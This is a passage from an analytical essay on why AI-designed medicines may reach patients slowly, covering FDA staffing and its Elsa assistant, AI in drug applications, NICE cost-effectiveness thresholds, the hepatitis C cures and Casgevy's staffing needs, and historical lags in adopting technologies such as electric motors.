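This is evidence against the idea that each approval needs a set number of people, but it is weaker than it looks. Pink Sheet reported that the layoffs of April 2025 spared reviewers and inspectors but cut the project managers, lawyers and policy experts who support them. The number of reviewers may therefore have fallen by less than 19 percent, although many later left voluntarily. Staff may also have protected work with deadlines and let other work slip. BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) quotes company leaders who found meetings slower and advice on early and mid-stage trials worse. They have an interest in getting more of the agency's time, but if they are right, the damage will show up in badly designed trials several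 years from now.

But hiring more reviewers has made a large difference in the past, when applications were sitting in a queue. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. The median standard review fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. More staff would probably make a large difference again if a queue formed.

Rebuilding has been slow. Early in 2026 the drug centre was hiring more people but still losing staff faster than it added them, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*. By summer the agency planned to fill 2,200 posts, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, found more than 1,000 still open in November. Many of the managers who took early retirement had decades of experience. PharmaVoice quotes an expert who thinks they were the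 people best able to find a way forward for unusual applications. New graduates can't quickly replace that knowledge, and it isn't obvious that software can.

### Elsa, the FDA's own AI assistant

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot meant to help its staff read, write and summarise. In the weeks before, the government had asked for an 11.5 percent cut to the agency's budget and expected AI to help make up for it, according to *FDA proposes FY 2026 budget; Makary offers details on staff attrition* (Mezher, 2025).

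*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some staff found Elsa accurate and useful, while others had seen it give wrong answers. Agency officials said that month that Elsa could not make things up when working from a library of documents, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation. In July, six current and former officials told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that don't exist, and one said that anything you don't have time to double-check is unreliable (summarised in PharmExec, 2025).

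None of these accounts includes an error rate, so they don't show how good Elsa was at the time, and the models available in late 2026 are much better. An invented study is one of the easier mistakes to catch, because a reviewer who searches for the study won't find it. But if a summary of 2,000 pages leaves out two cases of liver damage, a reviewer may notice only by reading the pages.

The FDA announced Elsa 4.0, a new version of its AI assistant, in May 2026. It can draft documents, analyse data and run custom agents that staff set up for particular tasks, and it came with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 data sources (Hogan Lovells, 2026). One office uses AI to sort public comments on draft rules. Reviewers remain responsible for directing the assistant and checking its output (Morgan Lewis, 2025). *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the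 pace of the agency's AI plans as uncertain because its leadership has changed so many times.

### AI in the application itself

Companies use AI too. The FDA's drug centre received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In January 2025 the agency published draft advice on evidence produced with AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*.

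The draft sets out seven steps. Suppose the maker of the kidney pill wants to use an AI model to measure scarring in patients' biopsies. First, the company states the question, which is whether the pill reduces scarring. Second, it states the context of use, which is exactly what the model does and what other evidence there is. Third, it assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The risk is lower if a pathologist also reads every slide than if the model's score is the only measurement. In the last four steps, the company plans tests of the model, carries them out, writes up the results and decides whether the model is good enough for this use.

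The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover a drug, so an AI-designed molecule needs as much evidence as any other but no extra paperwork. Henderson (2026) points out in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the guidance was still a draft more than a year after the deadline for comments, and the FDA's list of drug guidances issued up to October 20, 2026 doesn't include a final version. In January, the FDA and its European counterpart agreed on ten principles for using AI, but these aren't binding.

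The draft also leaves out the use of AI to write submissions, where it may save the most labour. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Wegovy, has said that its system, built on Anthropic's Claude, drafts a clinical trial report in about ten minutes instead of more than ten weeks. Both companies have reasons to publicise such a figure, and people still have to check each report. But many companies pay whole departments of specialists to write these reports, and much of that work could disappear.

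If AI makes writing cheaper, companies may send regulators more applications, and longer ones. They can add analyses that nobody would have paid a statistician to run, and each AI model may need a report on its reliability. Suppose the FDA's staff can handle 100 applications a year, and AI raises the number submitted to 150 and the reading time for each by 20 percent. The total work would rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. At their current speed, the staff would finish only 83 applications in the first year and leave 67 waiting. To keep up, they would need to cut the time per application by 44 percent, or by 55 percent if there were 19 percent fewer staff.

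A tool like Elsa might manage that for summaries and routine checks. But one AI system would then be expanding the file and another condensing it, and both could introduce errors. The agency could also limit the length of applications or refuse badly organised ones, at no cost.

The FDA could also hire more staff, because companies help to pay for them. In the year to September 2026, companies paid about $4.7 million to submit a full application and roughly another $440,000 a year for each approved product. More applications don't automatically bring in more money, because the law sets a total for the fees each year, adjusted for workload, and the FDA divides that total among the companies. The agency's current agreement with industry, which runs until September 2027, also commits it to hiring goals, and the two sides finished negotiating the next agreement in May. A surge in applications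 would therefore probably lead to more reviewers after a delay, unless politicians prevented it, as they did in 2025 even though fees cover much of the cost.

### Reforms that would change the need for staff

In June 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced vouchers promising a decision within one or two months on drugs that served national priorities, such as low prices or production in the United States. By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs include a weight-loss pill from Eli Lilly and the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness.

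It is hard to tell how much of that speed would be possible for ordinary drugs. Two people told the Associated Press (2026) that staff chose some of the early drugs because they would be quick to review. Much of the remaining speed came from reviewing voucher drugs first, which takes reviewers away from other applications. For Lilly's pill, the agency cut the 60-day check to two weeks, and a person involved said staff had to keep going even though key data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing.

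Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, says the FDA can't do its usual detailed review in that time and doesn't have the resources to try. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS reported. A 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues also suggests that hurrying may be risky. They found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the agency disputed their data.

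In January 2026 Reuters reported that the reviewers had delayed decisions on two voucher drugs, one of them after a patient's death. Two outside experts found this reassuring, and it does suggest that the reviewers were willing to miss the target when the evidence was poor. The first voucher drugs were approved only about a year ago, so nobody can yet compare their safety with that of other drugs.

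The scheme may now be over. Reuters reported on November 12 that the FDA had shelved it, though the health department denies this. No company has received a new voucher since Makary resigned in May. The FDA approved one of the scheme's latest drugs, for pancreatic cancer, about as fast as it usually approves a breakthrough cancer drug, under procedures that already existed.

**Safety tests without animals.** Since 2022, US law has not required animal tests before a drug is tried in people. Companies can submit other evidence, such as results from computer models or from human cells grown in small devices that imitate an organ. In March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on how to use these methods. In June it issued draft guidance on using a mathematical model of a drug's effects to choose the first human dose.

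The best argument for alternatives to animal testing is that results from animals can be misleading. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Human cells react strongly to the antibody in the right kind of test. In a later study, chips containing human liver cells identified 87 percent of a set of drugs that had passed animal tests but harmed patients' livers.

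The argument against dropping animal tests is that a liver chip can reveal only harm to the liver. A pathologist who examines a rat looks at every organ, including ones nobody expected the drug to harm, and the rat may have taken the drug for six months. Until there are good substitutes for these examinations, dropping animal tests would move some of the risk to the first human volunteers. Fewer animal tests would mean less work for animal technicians, veterinarians and pathologists, and more for cell biologists and modellers. For some years, regulators would need people who can judge evidence from both animal tests and the newer methods.

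In Australia, most early trials can start without the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, assessing the data first. An ethics committee of doctors, researchers, a lawyer and members of the public reviews the trial, often with advice from a toxicologist. Once the committee and the hospital agree, the company notifies the regulator, pays a small fee and can begin. The regulator can still stop a trial, and it reviews some riskier products in advance, such as certain cell therapies. Before a first trial in the United States, a company sends its animal and manufacturing data to the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the agency can object.

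Australia's scheme can't save much waiting time, because the FDA's 30-day wait is already short and the Australian committee also needs several weeks. The bigger saving is in preparing the documents, which can be much simpler than those the FDA requires. If AI led companies to test many more molecules in small first trials, Australia's regulator would need few extra staff, but the committees would have more to read.

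The main safety objection is that an ethics committee may know less than FDA reviewers, who see confidential files from every company. If a rival's similar molecule has damaged kidneys, the reviewers know it, but a committee in Melbourne may not. Committee members may also lack the training to spot a problem in an animal study, so the quality of the outside toxicologist matters a great deal. Early trials are small and closely watched, so a mistake would harm few people, though it could harm them badly.

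### Who has to sign

US law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs. The secretary has delegated it to the FDA's commissioner, who delegates it to the directors of the drug offices. They normally make the decision after consulting the review team. The law doesn't explicitly say that a human must sign, presumably because nobody who wrote it imagined anything else. But it does require the secretary to make findings about safety and effectiveness, and under present rules only a person can hold that office or receive its powers. An official could probably adopt a review written entirely by AI, as long as the official had really considered it and the agency could defend its reasons in court.

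European law requires every drug manufacturer to employ a "qualified person", who certifies each batch before sale, and every company to name another person responsible for safety monitoring. In the United States, a responsible official at the company signs the application, and knowingly making a false statement in it is a crime.

These rules support the claim that people must do part of the work, and those people need long training. But the rules create few jobs, because a handful of office directors can sign every approval for the about 50 entirely new drugs a year. The number of reviewers depends on how much checking those directors want before they sign.

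The voucher scheme showed how seriously officials take signing a drug approval. A committee of senior leaders voted on the drugs, and staff reviewers had no vote. George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, declined to sign approvals because of doubts about whether the scheme was legal, according to people who spoke to the Associated Press. Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, was asked next and also declined after looking into the legal position. Mallika Mundkur, a deputy chief medical officer, eventually took on the job. In November, nine voucher drugs were still waiting for a decision. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that Brenner will soon be acting commissioner again.

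## Deciding who pays and putting the discovery into use

Investors fund a drug's development in the hope of making a profit if the trials succeed. Health systems and insurers decide whether to buy the drug, using budgets that must also cover everything else their patients need. AI has given investors far more candidate drugs to choose from, but it has so far done little to enlarge those budgets.

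### Too many drugs for the same targets

Bruce Booth, who invests in young biotechnology companies at Atlas Venture, believes in AI but argued in October 2026 that it will make the drug industry less productive before making it more productive. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Small teams can now design molecules that used to require a large research department. But AI models learn from known biology, so they work best on well-understood proteins, and many companies end up with drugs for the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets. These programmes will compete for toxicology laboratories, factories that can make trial batches, and patients. He expects matters to get worse for three to five years.

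Drug companies do crowd around the same targets. L.E.K.'s *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-target pairs in development involve 37 targets, or about 90 pairs per target. Companies tested around 100 new targets a year before the pandemic, but only 30 in 2024. Much of this happened before today's AI models existed, so AI can't be the main cause, though it could easily make the problem worse.

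Booth is more worried about poor returns than about money running out. Suppose that drugs against one target can earn a total of $3 billion after the costs of making and selling them. If five companies each spend $200 million on development, they spend $1 billion and make a combined profit of $2 billion. If 20 companies each spend that much, they spend $4 billion and lose $1 billion overall, although one or two may still make a large profit. Booth acknowledges that patients may get a better drug. The 20 companies would also employ about four times as many trial staff as the five while the trials lasted, but investors who had lost money would probably fund fewer trials afterwards.

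Booth compares this with the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001 Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that the genome would lead companies to pursue unproven targets, and that failures and costs would rise. Booth thinks they were right. The comparison has two weaknesses. The number of new drugs per dollar had already been falling for half a century, so the genome can't explain most of the decline. The genome also gave companies too many unfamiliar targets, whereas Booth complains that AI produces too many drugs for familiar targets, and such drugs should fail less often.

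Trial capacity can also grow. *Biotech coming of age*, a news feature in Nature Biotechnology, notes that China now offers cheap and rapid early testing in people. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, wants to double the number of promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The number of patients is harder to increase. If 20 companies all want people with the same uncommon cancer, paying hospitals more won't increase the number of people who have it.

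For now, investors have plenty of money but are choosy. Orrick's *Life Sciences Snapshot* (2026) reports that US life-science companies raised more venture capital in 2025 than in either of the two previous years, in fewer deals. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-design spinout, raised $5 billion in November 2026 without having started a trial in people. That would pay for many large trials if the company chose to run them. Michael Santoro argues in ProMarket that investors have funded the search for molecules, which was never the expensive part. This may be changing, as Morris (2026) finds in *Beyond Discovery* that investors increasingly ask which company can help run the trial that proves a drug works.

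### Who picks the drugs

Venture capitalists, research directors and company boards decide which drug candidates to fund. They need to know whether the target matters in the disease, whether a factory could make the molecule, how many rivals are ahead, and whether anyone will eventually pay for it. They find it hardest to judge how far to trust the laboratory results. Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry's productivity, considers the trustworthiness of those results the most important factor in drug research, according to Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell*.

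Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 80 percent of the good drugs and 20 percent of the bad ones. Then 40 good drugs and 190 bad ones go into trials, so 17 percent of the drugs in trials will work. If a better test still passes 80 percent of the good drugs but only 10 percent of the bad ones, that share rises to 30 percent. Putting ten times as many similar candidates through the original test leaves it at 17 percent.

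Investors already use AI to survey a field, find companies and look for weaknesses in their claims, according to BioCentury's *Where AI is integrating into the biotech venture funnel* (2026). It will take years to learn whether their returns improve, the article adds, but few jobs depend on whether they do. A venture firm with a few dozen staff can invest hundreds of millions of dollars, so even if the number of candidates doubled, choosing among them would require few additional people.

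Some promising candidate treatments never get money for development. Dattani and Trefethen, in *Hard Drugs*, a 2025 podcast about medical innovation, discuss lithium orotate, a supplement that some researchers want to investigate for delaying Alzheimer's disease. Anyone can sell lithium, so no company could charge enough to recover the cost of a large trial. New antibiotics sell badly for a different reason, because doctors hold them in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. Britain now pays for some antibiotics by annual subscription, regardless of how few doses doctors use. AI could suggest a hundred more antibiotics, but companies would still need a government to offer this kind of payment.

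### How England decides what a drug is worth

Once a regulator has approved a drug, a health system has to decide whether to buy it. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS), which normally has to fund the medicines NICE recommends. NICE recommends 91 percent of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a state that people rate at 0.6 of full health counts as 0.6. Analysts then work out what each additional QALY costs:

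cost per QALY gained = (cost with the new drug − cost with current care) / (QALYs with the new drug − QALYs with current care)

Suppose the kidney pill costs £3,000 a year and patients take it for ten years, a total of £30,000. It saves £6,000 per patient by preventing some dialysis, so the net cost is £24,000. On average, patients live one year longer at a quality of 0.7, which adds 0.7 QALYs. Their quality of life is also 0.05 higher for ten years, which adds 0.5. The pill therefore costs £24,000 / 1.2 = £20,000 per QALY, ignoring the discount that NICE applies to costs and benefits in later years.

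Since April 2026 the standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. NICE generally recommends drugs that fall below this range and normally refuses those above it. Within the range, the committee also considers factors such as how uncertain the evidence is, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). Bean, Monteil and Hewitt point out in *How have NICE committees applied the new cost effectiveness thresholds* that committees can choose which figure in the range to apply. The kidney pill costs £20,000 per QALY, so it passes easily.

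The threshold also limits what a company can charge. Under the old upper limit of £30,000, the maker of the kidney pill could have charged at most £4,200 a year. Under the new limit it can charge up to £4,800 for the same benefit, so some of the additional spending may go on higher prices. NICE expects the change to let it recommend only three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year.

The company's health economists and statisticians build the model behind these figures, and a university team checks it for faults. A committee of doctors, economists, statisticians, NHS managers and members of the public then hears from patients and specialists and makes a recommendation. If all this work took five person-years per medicine, which is probably a generous estimate, 70 medicines a year would require 350 full-time workers.

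### Good value for each patient, too expensive for everyone

If 400,000 people in England could benefit from the kidney pill, treating them all at £3,000 each would cost the NHS £1.2 billion a year. The NHS in England spends roughly £20 billion a year on medicines, so the pill would add about 6 percent to that. The savings on dialysis would come mostly in later years, too late to help with this year's budget.

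England has a separate budget-impact test for this problem. When the test began in 2017, it applied to products that would cost the NHS more than £20 million in any of their first three years. The government's 2024 pricing agreement with drug makers provided for raising that limit to £40 million. The kidney pill would cost 30 times the higher limit. When a product exceeds the limit, NHS officials negotiate with the company, usually for a discount or a cap on total spending. If they can't agree, the NHS can ask NICE for more time to introduce the drug, normally up to three years instead of about three months. Doctors might then start with the patients whose kidneys are failing fastest.

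A discount would help more here than extra staff. If the company halved its price, the NHS would save £600 million a year. No improvement to the economic model could save nearly as much, because the model already shows that the pill is good value.

### The hepatitis C cures

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly scars the liver. Before 2011, the usual treatment was up to 48 weeks of interferon injections plus another drug. It cured only about half of patients and made many feel wretched. In December 2013, the FDA approved Gilead's sofosbuvir, a daily pill. Drug combinations that included it soon cured more than 90 percent of patients in 12 weeks, with few side effects.

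Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course of its hepatitis C cure in the United States, or $1,000 a pill. About three million Americans had the virus, so treating all of them at that price would have cost around $250 billion, nearly as much as the country then spent in a year on all prescription drugs from pharmacies. The cure was still often good value, because it prevented liver cancer and transplants. But the savings could come 20 years later, when the patient might have a different insurer.

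Many state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, paid for the pills only if patients had advanced liver scarring. Some also demanded proof that patients had stopped drinking or using drugs, or let only specialists prescribe the pills. A US Senate investigation found that Medicaid spent $1.3 billion, before discounts, on Gilead's drug in 2014 and treated less than 2.4 percent of its infected patients.

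England had the same problem even though NICE had judged the pills good value. At a list price of about £35,000 per patient, treating the estimated 160,000 people with the virus would have cost £5.6 billion. NHS England delayed introducing the pills, then paid to treat about 10,000 patients in 2016–17, starting with the sickest.

Competition did the most to end the restrictions. AbbVie launched a rival treatment in December 2014, and insurers used the rivalry to negotiate large discounts. By 2017 AbbVie was selling an eight-week course for $26,400. Meanwhile, federal officials had warned states that their restrictions might be illegal, and patients had won several lawsuits. In 2019 Louisiana agreed to pay a fixed annual amount for as many pills as it needed, and NHS England made a deal with three manufacturers to find and treat more patients.

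Egypt, where more than 10 percent of people may have carried the hepatitis C virus, moved much faster. Gilead agreed to sell the country a course of treatment for about $900, and local companies then made cheaper copies. The government screened nearly 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019, and treated those infected. Dattani and Trefethen report that infections have since fallen close to zero. They add that many infected prisoners in the United States still go untreated because prisons haven't budgeted for the pills.

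The pills needed far less expertise than the injections they replaced. In a trial in Washington, DC, published in 2017, nurse practitioners and general doctors took a three-hour course and then cured about as large a share of their patients as specialists did. Rules that let only specialists prescribe the pills had therefore created unnecessary work for specialists, though the rules saved money because fewer patients got the drug. Anyone who counted the specialists involved in 2015 would have greatly overestimated how many the cure required.

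### Casgevy, a cure that needs a transplant unit

Sickle-cell disease is an inherited illness that makes red blood cells bend out of shape and block small blood vessels, causing severe pain and damaging organs. Casgevy, a treatment for it from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, was the first approved medicine based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Britain's regulator approved it on November 16, 2023, and the FDA on December 8. It edits the patient's own blood stem cells so that they make fetal haemoglobin, which people normally stop producing soon after birth and which prevents the cells from bending. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients whom researchers had followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

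Each patient first has tests of the heart, lungs, liver and kidneys, and usually sees a fertility specialist, because the treatment can cause infertility. The patient then has blood transfusions for at least eight weeks. Nurses give a drug that moves stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, then run the blood through a machine that collects the cells. Collection takes up to three days, and many patients have to come back and repeat it to provide enough cells. The hospital sends the cells to a factory, where editing and testing them can take up to six months.

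When the edited cells are ready, the patient goes into hospital for four days of chemotherapy, which kills the remaining stem cells in the bone marrow to make room for the edited ones. The infusion is quick, but the patient has almost no immune system until the new cells start working, so they stay in hospital for about four to six weeks. Doctors then monitor the patient for years.

A treatment centre needs an experienced stem-cell transplant team, cell-collection machines and nurses trained to use them, a laboratory that can handle frozen cells, and rooms that protect patients from infection. Few general hospitals have all this. By the end of September 2025, almost two years after the first approval, Vertex had reported 39 infusions worldwide, including some for a related disease, beta thalassaemia. About 165 patients had undergone at least one cell collection, so the number of infusions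 has presumably grown considerably since. Vertex estimates that about 60,000 people could be eligible in the regions where it sells the treatment.

The hours below compare Casgevy with a course of hepatitis C pills. They are assumptions and exclude factory work. A hepatitis C patient has blood tests, gets a prescription, takes the pills at home for 8 to 12 weeks and has a final test.

| Work per patient | Casgevy, staff hours | Hepatitis C pills, staff hours |
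|---|---|---|
| Tests, clinic visits and follow-up | 80 | 4 |
| Transfusions and cell collection | 100 | 0 |
| Ward nursing, five weeks, one nurse to three patients | 280 | 0 |
| Doctors, pharmacists and laboratory staff during treatment | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 560 | 5 |

At 1,700 hours per person-year, treating a thousand patients with Casgevy would take about 330 person-years of work, while treating a thousand with the pills would take three. Two equally important discoveries could therefore differ a hundredfold in how many trained people they need. Treating all 60,000 people eligible for Casgevy over ten years would take only about 2,000 full-time staff. But these staff would be hard to find quickly, because transplant doctors take years to train and already treat patients with leukaemia.

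Price also limits the use of Casgevy, which costs $2.2 million per patient in the United States before discounts. In England, NICE accepted a higher price than usual because of the health inequalities that people with sickle-cell disease face. US federal officials have negotiated a deal for state Medicaid programmes in which the manufacturer gives money back if the treatment doesn't work as promised.

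Later versions may need far fewer staff. Several companies are trying to edit blood stem cells inside the body, with an injection instead of a transplant. If that worked, it would eliminate most of the 560 hours, much as pills for hepatitis C replaced months of injections. AI could reduce the need for specialists by helping to find such a treatment, without taking over any of their tasks.

### Where Trefethen expects AI to help

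Jacob Trefethen funds medical research at Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker. In the podcast, he and Saloni Dattani discuss the obstacles that could keep a new medicine from patients even if AI became very good at science. He is most hopeful about discovery, especially finding new uses for existing drugs and combinations of cheap pills. He expects AI to help somewhat with testing whether drugs work, and less with proving them safe, because rare side effects appear only in large groups of people.

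Trefethen doubts that AI can quickly fix drug manufacturing. Factories can make simple pills for pennies, but antibodies, which must be grown in living cells, are still expensive after about 50 years of improvements. He thinks costs will fall mainly through large investments and small changes that engineers work out while running the plants. Delivering treatments could be even harder, since complicated ones need an expert present. He thinks robots might eventually help, but he is more hopeful about medicines safe enough to take without much monitoring.

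The remaining obstacles have little to do with intelligence. Companies neglect diseases of poor people, health systems fail to reach rural patients, and some parents refuse the measles vaccine. About 600,000 people a year die of malaria, although a cheap and effective drug has existed for decades. Trefethen considers trust the biggest uncertainty, since chatbots could give people better medical information than their friends do, or make good information hard to find among fakes. He expects AI systems to recommend reforms that people already know about, such as subscriptions for antibiotics, but governments would still have to adopt them.

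His doubts about manufacturing and delivery are from 2025, and better robots could weaken them. Decades of access to a cheap drug have not ended malaria, so that example doesn't depend on what AI could do in 2025.

### Work that AI can take over, and choices it can't settle

AI is well suited to much of the work around payment. It can build an economic model like the one for the kidney pill, search for studies to put into it, and rerun it with thousands of different assumptions. In the United States, it can fill in the forms insurers require before they agree to pay, and insurers can use it to read them. For Casgevy, it could schedule the collection machine, the factory and the hospital bed for each patient. AI is easier to introduce for administration than for treating patients, according to Reiter (2026) in *AI in Healthcare*, and clinicians mostly want help with administration. But a hospital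 may decide that a new scanner is a better use of its money than AI.

Pfizer already uses AI to draft documents and to summarise thousands of safety reports from the 140 countries where it sells drugs. Newsroom America also repeats MIT Technology Review's point that a drug company needs several thousand people for manufacturing, regulatory work and sales. Most such companies grew up before these tools existed, so a new one might need fewer office staff. The savings in patient care would be smaller. If paperwork and scheduling took 60 of Casgevy's 560 hours, automating all of it would save 11 percent, and the patient would still need nurses day and night for five weeks.

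Other decisions are political, and more analysts wouldn't settle them. NICE says that elected governments should decide how much the health service spends overall, and it could not raise its threshold without a direction from a minister. In *Prescription Drugs*, an answer to a question in Parliament, health minister Merron (2026) explains that the government agreed to raise the threshold as part of a trade deal with the United States.

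Analysts had already studied where to set the threshold. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS gains one QALY for about every £13,000 it spends on existing services. If that is right, spending £26,000 on a new drug that adds one QALY means other patients lose two. The drug industry disputes such estimates, and the ABPI complains in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* that the threshold had not moved for over 20 years, while prices in general rose a great deal. Better data could narrow the disagreement about what the NHS gives up, but ministers would still have to decide how much health to trade for exports or for investment by drug companies.

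The same goes for fairness. NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of extremely rare diseases, so it will pay up to ten times as much for the same gain in health when the disease is extremely rare. An AI system could calculate how many other patients would lose out as a result, but people who agree on that number can still disagree about whether the higher threshold is fair. When NHS England could afford hepatitis C pills for only 10,000 people a year, it had to choose between treating the sickest first and treating those most likely to infect others.

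AI might do most to increase budgets for buying new treatments by making whole countries richer. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that the world economy is too small to support transformative new medicine. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work in general, so the argument suits their business. But Trefethen, who has no such interest, also thinks complicated treatments will reach many people only if economies grow. Health spending per person is about $12,000 a year in the United States and about $90 in Nigeria. Even the $900 that Gilead charged Egypt for a hepatitis C cure would use up ten years of health spending for one person in Nigeria.

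## How long earlier technologies took to reach practice

Shortages of money, unsuitable factories and politics delayed many inventions long before AI. Economists and medical researchers have measured these delays, and people who argue about AI often quote the results. The measured delay can change greatly depending on which dates researchers choose for the invention and for its use in practice.

Electric motors took decades to become the main source of mechanical power in American factories. Thomas Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and two years later electric motors were driving factory machines. In 1900 they still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts electricity's share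 at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

| End point | Year | Lag from 1881 |
|---|---|---|
| First motors drive factory machines | 1883 | 2 years |
| Electricity supplies half of factory power | About 1919 | 38 years |
| Electricity supplies nearly 80 percent | 1929 | 48 years |

Someone who started with Michael Faraday's first simple motor, from 1821, would add 60 years to each figure.

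### An average of 45 years

The best-known comparison across countries is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Comin and Hobijn (2010). It covers 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded when most countries first used a given technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew later. In their model, use depends on national income, a steady trend and the logarithm of years since adoption. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between year 5 and year 10, but by less than 0.10 between year 50 and year 55. A country where steamship tonnage is still climbing steeply therefore probably started later than one where it has levelled off.

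An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives the average lag as 47 years and shows the results for steam and motor ships. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. The estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years. The average is a poor guide to how soon an invention reaches its first users, because it includes countries that were poor, colonised or at war for much of the period. The median lag was 35 years, lower than the average because a few century-long lags pull the average up.

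The method also often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs, but discarded almost a third of them because the model dated adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention.

Newer technologies have spread faster. In the draft, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization. The average lag was 41 years, but the differences between technologies are more informative.

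| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 73 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 years | 86 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years | 35 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 years | 16 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 63 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years | 21 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 43 |
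| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 32 |

Some of the invention dates are debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on the roads in the 1890s. The average country in their data adopted electric cars around 2010, which was 37 years after the prototype, well over a century after the first electric cars, and 19 years after the first lithium-ion batteries went on sale.

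The table also shows no sign that technologies spread more slowly when they need highly trained people. Kidney transplants need surgeons, immunologists and specialised nurses, yet they spread in 14 years, while tractors, which a farmer can learn to drive in a few days, took 65. The comparison is rough because the transplant figures cover far fewer countries, probably ones with good hospitals. Farmers also needed money, fuel and large enough fields before a tractor was worth buying, and none of these depends much on training.

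### Why factories kept their steam engines

Electric motors spread slowly through factories mainly because the old equipment still worked. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who bought electric motors usually had each one turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy but changed little about the building or the way people worked.

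The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory, instead of lining them up along a shaft. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, because they no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts. A fault or a change in one department no longer stopped the whole factory. These changes raised output from the same equipment and labour, which Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers more important than the energy savings.

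An owner usually needed a new building to get these gains. Suppose a new electric factory costs $100,000 and saves $5,000 a year. The return is 5 percent, so the owner may well keep the old factory. Twenty years later, the old factory needs $60,000 of repairs. Replacing it now costs only $40,000 more than repairing it, so the same saving is a return of 12.5 percent, and the owner may decide to build even if the motor has not improved.

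Other things changed around 1920. David and Wright report that electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, as large power stations served wider regions and town governments lost control of utilities. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices in about a decade. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital together had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

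Very little of the delay was spent working, since nobody was redesigning the factory while its owner waited for a steam engine to wear out. The redesign itself created work for engineers and electricians. David and Wright argue that electrified factories also valued experienced, reliable employees more, because one mistake could interrupt the whole flow of production. But employers had another reason to raise their hiring standards, since they could no longer count on a steady supply of new immigrants, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to electricity.

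### Seventeen years from research to patients

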